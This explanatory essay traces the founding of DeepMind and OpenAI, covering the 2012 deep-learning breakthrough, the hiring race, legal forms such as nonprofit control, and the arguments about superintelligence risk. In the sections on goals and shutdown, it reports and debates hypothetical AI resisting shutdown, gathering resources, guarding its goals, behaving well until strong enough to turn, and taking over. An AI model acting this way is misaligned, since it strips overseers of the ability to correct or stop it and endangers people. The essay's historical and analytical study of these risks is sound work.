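# Why DeepMind and OpenAI were founded: fear of superintelligence and of corporate control, and the governance structures that followed

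## What did AI research look like in 2010, and who could own it?

DeepMind and OpenAI are two leading artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI as a charity in San Francisco in December 2015. Founders of both laboratories believed that machines far more capable than people could arrive within decades and could be disastrous. Many of them also feared that a single company or person would control those machines, and they looked for legal arrangements to prevent it. Few AI researchers in 2010 shared either fear.

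### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. A system that could translate a contract, then learn to audit the firm's accounts, then plan its move to a new office, each about as well as a competent employee, would be AGI, while a program that only translates would not. People in the field use the term loosely. TIME's profile of Legg describes AGI as AI that can do practically any cognitive task a human can. Legg himself later defined it as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks that people can usually do. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, complained that this moved the goal posts from the definition he and Legg had discussed in public a year earlier.

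Superintelligence means an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. Chess programs already beat every human player, but only at chess. A superintelligence would outdo the best physicists, lawyers, programmers and negotiators at their own work.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future. An engineered disease that could kill everyone is an example. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered.

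Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Suppose a company tells a system to reduce customer complaints, and the system hides the complaint form. The company counts fewer complaints, but the problems it wanted fixed remain.

### A sceptical field

The best record of what leading researchers thought about AI's long-term future dates from August 2009. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), had asked a panel to consider the subject. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng, Tom Mitchell and Sebastian Thrun among the members. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, and about a large-scale loss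 of control. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. It saw value in more research on how to verify the behaviour of complex systems, but did not treat it as urgent. According to the same report, AI scientists openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

About five years later, Bart Selman, the panel's co-chair, gave a similar account of the mood in the slides for his talk *Intelligence Explosion*. He recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist.

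Earlier embarrassments probably contributed to this caution. Open Philanthropy (2016) collected forecasts from the field's first decades. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a really useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. After several such misses, a young researcher had little to gain from talking about human-level machines. Shane Legg later recalled that in the early 2000s the subject "would put you on the lunatic fringe" (Kris Yotam's wiki, *Shane Legg*). Hassabis seems to have felt the same awkwardness in August 2010. An article that the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) republished in part describes him stalling on a conference stage in San Francisco just before he says "AGI" aloud.

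A few small organisations did study the danger. The Singularity Institute, a US charity that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 to study threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI. It closed in 2024. Both organisations mainly produced arguments and papers, and neither had the staff or money of a large laboratory. In a 2009 blog post, quoted in the forum post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI*, Legg criticised what he took to be the Singularity Institute's view that only one centrally coordinated and provably correct design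 could be safe. He called this betting on one horse. He preferred a parent organisation that would fund several promising teams, as a venture capital firm does, and drop those that made no progress.

### Neural networks before 2012

Deep learning, the technique that later made AGI look closer, was out of fashion. It uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them until the network gives the right answers on examples. ACM, the computing society that gives the Turing Award, said in its 2018 award announcement that Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had been among a small group still committed to neural networks in the early 2000s. Its magazine, Communications of the ACM, wrote that the field had once treated the approach with "skepticism (if not outright derision)".

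Neural networks were a minority interest in 2010, but researchers had not abandoned them, and award publicity tends to exaggerate how isolated their supporters were. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy"*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber disputed the claim that the mainstream had largely forsaken image-recognition networks until 2012. He pointed to a 2011 contest in recognising traffic signs, where a neural network made half as many errors as people did. In *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton date the revival of interest among speech researchers to 2009, when two graduate students slightly beat the best existing system on a standard test.

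Universities did most of the publicly visible AI research. Academia still released most of the significant machine-learning models in 2014, according to a Stanford count cited in Silicon Republic's *Industry has overtaken academia in AI dominance, report claims* (2023). Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, in research summarised by MIT Sloan, put industry's share of the largest AI models at 11% in 2010. Firms such as Microsoft and Google had widely adopted ideas from machine learning, but the research itself stayed "under the radar", according to The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*.

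### The 2012 result

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 its makers ran a yearly contest on part of it. Each team trained a program on about 1.2 million photographs and then had it sort new ones into 1,000 categories. The program could make five guesses per photograph, and the judges counted an error only if all five were wrong.

The winners of the first two ImageNet contests, in 2010 and 2011, fed a statistical classifier with features that people had designed, such as descriptions of local edges and textures. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, found no deep-learning entries in either year. Progress was slow, with the winning error rate falling from 28.2% to 25.8%, according to the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

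In 2012 Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet contest with a deep neural network. Their paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reports an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the second-best entry. The 15.3% version had trained on extra images, but a version trained only on the contest's own images still achieved 16.4%. The next year's contest attracted 24 teams, more than the previous three years combined. The vast majority used deep networks of the same kind, and the winning error fell to 11.7%.

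The Toronto team trained its system for five to six days on two graphics cards sold for video games, which a university could easily afford. But Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve simply with faster chips and bigger datasets. If so, better AI depended partly on buying more compute, the computing hardware and time needed to train and run AI systems.

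According to an OpenAI analysis reproduced by Dotan and Milli, the compute used for landmark AI results doubled about every two years before 2012 and every 3.4 months afterwards. Annual growth therefore rose from a factor of about 1.4 to a factor of more than ten. Dotan and Milli argue that this change also shifted power, because a field that judges methods by how they perform with vast data and hardware favours the few organisations that have both.

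### Industry hires the researchers

Companies competed for AI researchers before they competed for chips. Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever had formed a company, DNNresearch, with no other staff. In *The Secret Auction That Set Off the Race for AI Supremacy* (2021), Metz, a journalist who wrote a history of the period, reports that the Chinese firm Baidu offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to his work. Hinton then set up an auction to see whether he could get more, and ran it by email in December 2012 from a hotel room at Lake Tahoe. The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, which was two years old.

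Google won the bidding. The University of Toronto's announcement, *Google acquires U of T neural networks company*, gave no price, but a later article on a 3M company blog puts the winning bid at $44 million. Braun (2014) dates the purchase to March 2013. Krizhevsky and Sutskever moved to Google, and Hinton divided his time between the company and the university. According to Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, the company had also attracted Hinton by offering him the chance to run models "100 times bigger than anyone else's" (MIT Technology Review, *Is Google Cornering the Market on Deep Learning?*, 2014).

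Facebook formed a deep-learning group in September 2013. On 9 December it announced a full AI laboratory under LeCun, in partnership with New York University, where he remained a part-time professor. According to *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab* (2013), the aim was to harness the social network's "massive trove of data". In his own announcement, reprinted in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013), LeCun described an "ambitious, long-term goal" of major advances in AI. Amazon also opened a laboratory, and Ng later led research at Baidu.

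Companies bid fiercely for AI researchers because there were so few to hire. Bengio, who stayed at the University of Montreal, estimated in January 2014 that the world had only about 50 experts in deep learning, many of them still graduate students. The head of Microsoft Research compared their pay to the seven-figure salaries of some first-year professional quarterbacks. By 2015 the large technology companies were spending about $8.5 billion a year on AI deals, according to a data firm cited in The Economist's *Million-Dollar Babies*.

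The balance has not shifted back toward universities. Industry built 96% of the largest AI models in 2021, according to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson. In 2025, companies produced 87 notable AI models, while universities working alone produced one, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

MIT Technology Review's article ended with the question of what the first company to have a true AI would do with the power it gave. Bengio told the magazine not to worry, since industry was still far from that point. This was not much comfort to people who expected AGI within decades. If serious research now needed a company's money, they had to ask what kind of company that should be.

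### Four legal forms

The laboratories in this history used or considered four main legal forms. The table shows the usual rules for each, though an organisation's founding documents can change some of them.

| Legal form | Who appoints the board | To whom or what the directors owe their duty | Who receives the profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders | Shareholders |
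| US charity | Usually the existing directors | The charitable purpose | Nobody; the charity must spend them on its purpose |
| Public benefit corporation (US) | Shareholders | The company and its shareholders, balanced against a stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects | Shareholders |
| Company limited by guarantee (UK) | Usually its members | The company's purposes, if these are not to benefit the members | Usually nobody; most nonprofits' rules forbid payments to members |

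In an ordinary company, whoever buys a majority of the votes can replace the directors, whatever the founders promised one another. Good intentions are also a weak defence in court. In 2008 eBay, a minority shareholder in the classified-advertising site Craigslist, sued over measures that Craigslist's founders had taken to protect its public-spirited culture. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down the main measure, a plan to stop eBay from buying more shares, and held that directors who choose a for-profit form must accept the duties that come with it.

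A US charity has no owners, so nobody can buy it. Its directors usually choose their own successors, and the state attorney general can sue them if they misuse its assets. Staff may receive reasonable pay but no share of the profits. But a charity also has no shares to sell, so it must rely on donations, loans and earnings. This is a serious handicap when the compute behind leading results grows about tenfold a year. A charity can, however, own a business and appoint that business's board. This arrangement, called nonprofit control, lets investors put money into the business while the charity's directors keep the final say, at least on paper.

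Delaware, where many large US companies register, introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013, after DeepMind was founded but before OpenAI was. Directors of such a company may accept lower profits for the sake of its stated purpose, but the public has little power to make them do so. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance profit against that purpose, and they generally need to own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less.

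A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. British charities, clubs and professional bodies commonly use the form because it has no shares for an outsider to buy. The company's independence depends on who its members are. If a large corporation is the only member, that corporation can normally appoint and dismiss the directors much as a shareholder would.

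## How did the founders come to see superintelligence as a serious danger?

The founders cared about who would control an AI company because they expected such a company to build something more powerful than any earlier technology. They drew on an argument that mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers had developed over about fifty years. According to this argument, a machine as capable as its designers could soon become far more capable than they are. It could have almost any goal, including a harmful or pointless one, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. Nick Bostrom brought these claims together in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but some of the founders had encountered them years earlier.

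### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who broke German codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War. In 1960 IBM asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network, and he came to think such networks were as likely as ordinary programming to lead to an intelligent machine. In a 1965 paper he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and this "intelligence explosion", as Good called it, would leave human intelligence far behind.

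Good also made a rough argument about cost. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that building a machine as intelligent as a person was pointless because having children is easier. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

Good was hopeful at first. The filmmaker James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the famous passage usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." They also tend to drop Good's condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In a biographical note for an award ceremony, he wrote that he suspected "survival" in his opening sentence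 should be "extinction". He expected international competition to keep people from stopping the machines.

The main objection is that each improvement may be harder to find than the last, so that a machine working on its own design gains less and less. Shane Legg accepted in 2011 that self-improvement could turn out to be very fast or impossible. Believers in the danger can reply that it does not depend on endless self-improvement, since a few rounds might make a machine much more capable than its makers.

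Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, raised a different difficulty in a May 2011 call with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) is the edited record. Karnofsky argued that a program could not judge which changes to its own code made it more intelligent unless people had already worked out what general intelligence consists of. He noted that superhuman chess programs had come from people writing the right algorithm and running it on fast hardware. Tallinn thought it would be easier to use each early version of a system to help develop the next. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess from the rules alone, so the chess example no longer holds. Karnofsky's wider point was that the real world, unlike chess, has no complete set of rules for a program to practise on.

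### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a very intelligent machine need not have good values. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. His examples were an AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on one island, calculate digits of pi or make as many paperclips as possible.

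The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of intelligence, by which Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve a goal. A chess program is a small example. If a programmer reverses its scoring, the program will search for ways to lose as skilfully as it used to search for ways to win.

Some philosophers object that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom replied that the thesis could survive even if moral facts exist and motivate everyone who fully understands them, because a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty that understanding requires. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid a mild ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still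 be very good at planning to satisfy this preference.

This reply works, but it shows only that an intelligent machine with alien goals is possible. Whether anyone is likely to build one is an engineering question. Bostrom thought simple goals like counting sand would be technically easier to build into a machine than human values. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, interviewed in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis*, disagreed with him and others about how hard it would be to give an AI safe ethical principles.

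### Why a machine might resist shutdown

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that even harmless-looking goals could lead to harm. By "drives" he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His example, which he presented at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, was a robot built to win chess games. The robot can't win games after someone turns it off, so any plan that lets people do so scores badly against its goal. A sufficiently capable robot would therefore look for a plan that stops them.

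In a made-up example, suppose the robot expects to win 1,000 more games if it stays on and none if it is switched off. Resisting an engineer who tries to switch it off would succeed half the time, but even then the robot would win 10 fewer games. The expected value of each option is the sum of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. Resisting is worth 0.5 × 990 + 0.5 × 0 = 495 games, and obeying is worth 0. The robot has a reason to resist even if it doesn't fear death or dislike the engineer.

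The same reasoning applies to resources and to the goal itself. More computers and energy would help the robot play better chess, and its goal includes no respect for the people who own them. The robot would also avoid any change that made it prefer draughts, since it would then win fewer games of chess. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, compared such a robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

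A real machine might not pursue one goal so consistently. Omohundro thought that self-improvement would push it toward consistency. He gave the example of a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis, and who could therefore pay for one trip after another without ending up better off. A machine that examined its own design would have reason to remove flaws of this kind. Bostrom was more cautious, because removing inconsistencies takes effort and an agent that does not expect anyone to exploit them may lose little by keeping them.

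Bostrom nevertheless accepted the main conclusion, which he called instrumental convergence. Agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, including survival, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal might not limit an agent's use of resources. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using more resources to check that it had really made 32, as long as checking did not set back its other goals. He allowed that an agent with powerful rivals, or without easy ways to use new resources, might not find expansion worthwhile.

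Karnofsky questioned whether a powerful AI had to pursue goals at all. Google Maps works out a route but does not drive the car. In the same way, an advanced system could predict the consequences of different actions, report them and leave the choice to its user. Tallinn considered this arrangement unstable, because someone could easily attach a simple program that queries the system for the best action and then carries it out. Companies now build AI agents in roughly this way, by connecting a language model to software that acts on its output. Karnofsky himself worried that a person might use the system he described to gain control of the world. The founders would come to share this fear, as well as the fear of a machine with its own goals.

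### Bostrom's synthesis

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom combined these claims into a single scenario. If an intelligence explosion is fast, the first superintelligence could gain a lead that no rival can close. Its goals might have little to do with human welfare, in which case it would have reasons to take the resources people depend on, use the matter in their bodies, and remove anyone who might interfere.

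Testing might not reveal the problem in time. Bostrom had explained in his 2012 paper that a machine could promote human welfare for as long as cooperation served its goal. If it later found that it could achieve that goal better without people, its behaviour would change at once. Good behaviour while the machine was weak would therefore be poor evidence of how it would act once it became powerful.

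Bostrom's book became a New York Times bestseller. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarised it as claiming that superintelligence poses a greater danger than any earlier technology, including nuclear weapons. Davis disputed the assumption that much greater intelligence brings much greater power, and doubted that an off switch would be so hard to design. Both doubts matter because the scenario requires a machine that can outmanoeuvre a whole society as well as think faster than its members. Bostrom's case is much stronger as a reason to investigate before such machines exist than as a forecast of what they will do.

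### Legg, Hassabis and Tallinn

Legg reached these ideas before the other founders. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), he studied idealised agents that learn to perform well in a wide range of environments. He built on a definition of intelligence he had developed with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. The definition leaves the goals open, as Bostrom's later thesis does. Legg ended by considering the consequences of building such machines, and argued that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power. The Singularity Institute awarded him a prize of 10,000 Canadian dollars.

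In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no war or disaster intervened. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. Asked about human extinction caused by badly made AI, he put the chance of it happening within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that nobody had a good estimate. On his blog that December, he described his forecast as a distribution with a mean of 2028 and a peak at 2025.

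According to TIME, Legg says he first made this prediction more than two decades before the magazine's profile, which is earlier than the 2011 documents can confirm. He has kept the date, but *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* in The Decoder reports that his 50% for 2028 now refers to an AI that only matches typical people. He expects AI that covers the whole range of human ability three to six years after that.

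The 2011 interview also helps explain why Legg would build a technology he feared. Asked whether researchers should make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI, he saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue", because nobody agreed on what intelligence was or how a human-level system would work, so purely abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. He also thought awareness of the risk was too low, but worried that when it rose, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

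Most of the evidence for how Demis Hassabis came to see the danger comes from later recollections. A former chess prodigy and video-game designer, he was working in neuroscience at University College London when he heard Legg lecture in 2009 on machines more intelligent than people. Hassabis already wanted to build general AI, and by later accounts the lecture drew him to Legg because Legg took both its possibility and its danger seriously. Few others did, and Legg told TIME that he used to raise the timing and risks of AGI in conversation to see how people reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers". No published text by Hassabis from 2009 or 2010 sets out the argument for danger as Legg's thesis and interview do, so it is hard to tell how much he feared superintelligence when he founded DeepMind and how much his concern grew afterwards.

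How Tallinn came to this view is better documented. He told Karnofsky in 2011 that Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute was the first group to alert him to the problem, and that the AI developers he talked to were not always aware of it. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, and compared himself to a terminally ill patient who looks for a cure without asking whether the research will pay. He knew of two to five research groups that took safety seriously, and wanted many more, commercial or not. He later invested in DeepMind and helped found the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies.

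Dario Amodei, who later led research at OpenAI and co-founded its rival Anthropic, joined the 2011 call as a sceptic. Tallinn had compared safety research to defusing a bomb. Amodei thought the framework was so vague that its concepts might not apply to what actually happened. He argued that there might be no bomb, or that the actions people associated with defusing it might set it off. He also suggested that Google or Facebook might soon produce results that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted that most big companies would do so, with the possible exception of Google, and expected more from neuroscientists and AGI startups.

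### What experts expected in 2012 and 2013

Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher at Oxford, wanted to find out how widely experts shared such expectations. They asked four groups when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, and defined it as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Each respondent named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of it, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported these results:

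| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years of that level | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Participants in two 2012 conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
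| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

"Extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe. Respondents assigned another 13% on average to outcomes that were bad on balance, which gave Müller and Bostrom their headline figure of a 31% chance that the development would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Few respondents expected superintelligence to follow suddenly. Their median estimate was a 10% chance that it would arrive within two years of high-level machine intelligence.

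The overall figures give a misleading picture of the field. About two-thirds of the replies came from people at conferences that Müller or his Oxford colleagues had organised or hosted, and the AGI participants alone supplied 42% of the total. Many had attended because they already took the subject seriously. The most cited researchers are a better guide to mainstream opinion, though only 29 of them answered. They expected human-level AI about a decade later than the AGI group did and thought existential catastrophe a third as likely.

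Sceptics may also have avoided the survey. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, and three answered. None of the three expected the machines much later than the average for others in their group, but three replies are too few to show whether sceptics had avoided the survey.

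Even so, 8% is a high probability for the end of humanity, and it came from the group with the least connection to Bostrom. Skepticism seems to have eased since 2006, when 82% of those who answered a similar question at a Dartmouth College conference expected machines to take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or never to do it. But forecasts did not then get steadily earlier. In another team's 2016 survey of researchers, the median answer to the most similar question was 2057, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The AI Impacts researchers suspected that a stricter definition partly explained the later date.

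### Elon Musk

Musk learned about the subject partly from Hassabis. By later accounts, the two met in 2012 at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk described a colony on Mars as a refuge in case something went wrong on Earth, and Hassabis pointed out that a superintelligent machine could follow people there. Musk invested in DeepMind, and in June 2014 he told a television interviewer that he had put money into AI companies to keep an eye on the technology, which he thought could be dangerous.

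Musk was already worried about AI when Bostrom's book came out the following month, but the book gave him a detailed argument to recommend. On Twitter in August 2014 he told his followers to read it and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". That October he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that building AI was like "summoning the demon". A month later, in an online comment he soon deleted, he wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was advancing, and that something seriously dangerous could happen within five or ten years.

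These statements are good evidence that Musk was afraid before anyone proposed OpenAI, but they are less useful for explaining why. Musk has since described a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page as a turning point, but he has told that story mainly while competing with Google and OpenAI.

### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, whose founders included Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark, brought several dozen researchers, executives and philosophers to San Juan for a private conference on the future of AI. People who had written about the danger from outside the field could now discuss it with some of the field's best-known researchers. The attendees included Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman from DeepMind; Sutskever, who was still at Google; and Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical panel of 2009, also attended,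 as did Tom Mitchell, one of its members.

The institute published an open letter soon afterwards. The signatories called for more research to make AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". DeepMind's three founders signed, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. The letter did not mention human extinction or superintelligence, although newspapers often presented it as a warning about killer machines. The signatories wrote of avoiding "potential pitfalls", and an accompanying paper listed research topics ranging from law and employment to the long-term control of AI. People could sign the letter without accepting Bostrom's argument, as LeCun evidently did.

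Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research on AI safety, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. The institute held an open competition and announced grants to 37 projects that July. This was a large sum for a subject that had been discussed mainly at small charities and on blogs, and university researchers could now apply for funds to study it without joining one of those charities.

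### Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever

In early 2015, Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, published two blog posts about the danger. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman (2015) called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but less likely to kill everyone.

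The post follows Bostrom and Omohundro closely. Altman thought an evil machine was less likely than one that didn't care about people either way and wiped them out in pursuit of another goal, since most goals could make use of resources that people currently use. He compared this to people washing their hands without hating the bacteria on them. He recommended Bostrom's book as the best thing he had seen on the topic.

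Altman also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had learned that programs often achieve their targets in ways nobody predicted. An undergraduate adviser had told him that the brain might use a single algorithm for all its intelligence, so researchers could be "one algorithm away" from matching it, or completely off track. Altman inferred that progress might look slow for a long time and then accelerate out of control. He thought it sloppy to dismiss the danger because it seemed distant.

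In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman asked governments to regulate the development of superhuman machine intelligence, and proposed that the United States create a new agency to do so. Companies would regularly show regulators what their systems could do. Beyond a certain point, developers would work only on computers cut off from outside networks, and a person would have to approve each round of self-improvement. He wanted the first such machine to detect others under development but take no action against them. Altman admitted that nobody knew how to build in such rules and that he was not optimistic about the safeguards, except against accidents. He thanked Amodei "especially" for reading drafts. The title of Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) suggests that others were also calling for regulation.

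That June, Altman told an interviewer at a conference that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be great companies in the meantime. *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'* (Galef, 2015) reports this remark, as well as Altman's statements that he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety if he were president and that he had recently invested in a company working on it. The first remark fits what he had written a few months earlier, though it sounds like a joke. Those earlier posts predate both OpenAI and his disputes with Musk, so they are better evidence of his views in 2015 than anything either man has said since.

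Sutskever left much less evidence of his early views. He had helped produce the 2012 ImageNet result and knew better than most how quickly neural networks were improving. His presence in Puerto Rico shows that he had met the argument by January 2015, but not what he thought of it. In 2023 he, Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that the possibility of existential risk meant the world could not simply react to problems as they arose. By then he had spent more than seven years at OpenAI, so the statement is weak evidence of why he joined.

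### The researchers who disagreed

Several of the best-known people in AI thought these fears were misplaced. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, compared them to worrying about overpopulation on Mars when nobody had yet set foot there. Ng saw no realistic path from existing software to a machine that could turn against people. He thought talk of evil AI distracted from a nearer problem, the jobs that automation would take.

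Karnofsky had made a similar point to Tallinn in 2011, comparing early safety research to designing Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn accepted that the timing might be wrong but thought doing nothing was worse given the stakes. The disagreement was partly about when human-level AI would arrive. If it was centuries away, Ng was clearly right that other problems came first, but Legg expected it within twenty years.

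LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory, objected to the idea that machines would try to dominate or preserve themselves. He argued that people have such urges because evolution favoured ancestors who had them, and that a machine would have them only if someone built them in. This answers the fear of vengeful robots found in films, but not Omohundro's argument. His chess robot has no survival instinct and resists shutdown because it cannot win games while it is off. LeCun's better argument was that engineers choose a system's objectives and can design them with people's safety in mind. Omohundro also believed that careful design could counteract such drives, but the two disagreed about how difficult that would be, and no one could test the question on the systems of 2015.

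Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued in early 2016 that people had built aeroplanes first and worked out flight safety afterwards, and that if they had worried about crashes first, there might be no aeroplanes. He expected AI to become safe in the same way, and thought its benefits in medicine and transport were too valuable to delay.

The comparison works only if people survive their early mistakes and can learn from them. An air crash kills the people on board, but investigators can study the wreckage. Tallinn had told Karnofsky that a very fast jump to superintelligence was dangerous because people could not correct or reverse it. If AI improves gradually, Zuckerberg's method has a good chance of working, because weaker systems will fail visibly first. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI could not be sure that AI would improve gradually, and they had begun to ask who should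 be in charge if it did not.

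## How was DeepMind founded, and why did it sell itself to Google?

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman set up DeepMind as an ordinary company, sold shares to investors, and sold the company to Google in January 2014. Each sale brought in money that AGI research needed but gave outsiders more control. The founders tried to keep some control through conditions on the sale to Google, including a board to oversee their most powerful technology.

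The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than thirty hours and also drew on critics such as Suleyman, who had fallen out with Hassabis. Much of this testimony concerns events more than ten years earlier. Hal Hodson's investigation, *DeepMind and Google*, appeared in The Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis declined to be interviewed.

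### Why a company?

Hassabis had published influential work on memory and imagination and could probably have had an academic career. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss that DeepMind began with Legg's 2009 lecture, which forecast superintelligence by 2030. Near the end of the recording, a listener points out that Legg has described a threat to humanity but no remedy. Legg repeats the question, "How do we stop it?", and giggles. He had no safety plan at that stage, but he and Hassabis still went ahead with DeepMind.

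The clearest reason for founding DeepMind as a company was money. In Nobel Prize Outreach's *Demis Hassabis* (2024), an interview from the day he won a Nobel Prize, Hassabis said that ambitious science "costs a lot of money, so why not tap into private sector" funds, provided the work stays scientifically rigorous. He was speaking fourteen years after the founding, but his explanation fits the conditions of 2010. A university grant typically pays for a few students and assistants to work on a project that other academics have approved. Few academics would have approved a project to build AGI, which was then "a very unfashionable area", according to Hassabis in DeepMind's *From unlikely start-up to major scientific organisation* (2019).

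A company could also put all its researchers on one programme, while doctoral students each need their own thesis. This mattered to Hassabis because he hoped to gather the best AI scientists in a single team. According to a passage of Mallaby's book quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*, he imagined them in a secluded research centre, working only on the safe creation of superintelligence. He thought one careful project would be safer than several competing ones, whereas Legg had wanted to fund several teams.

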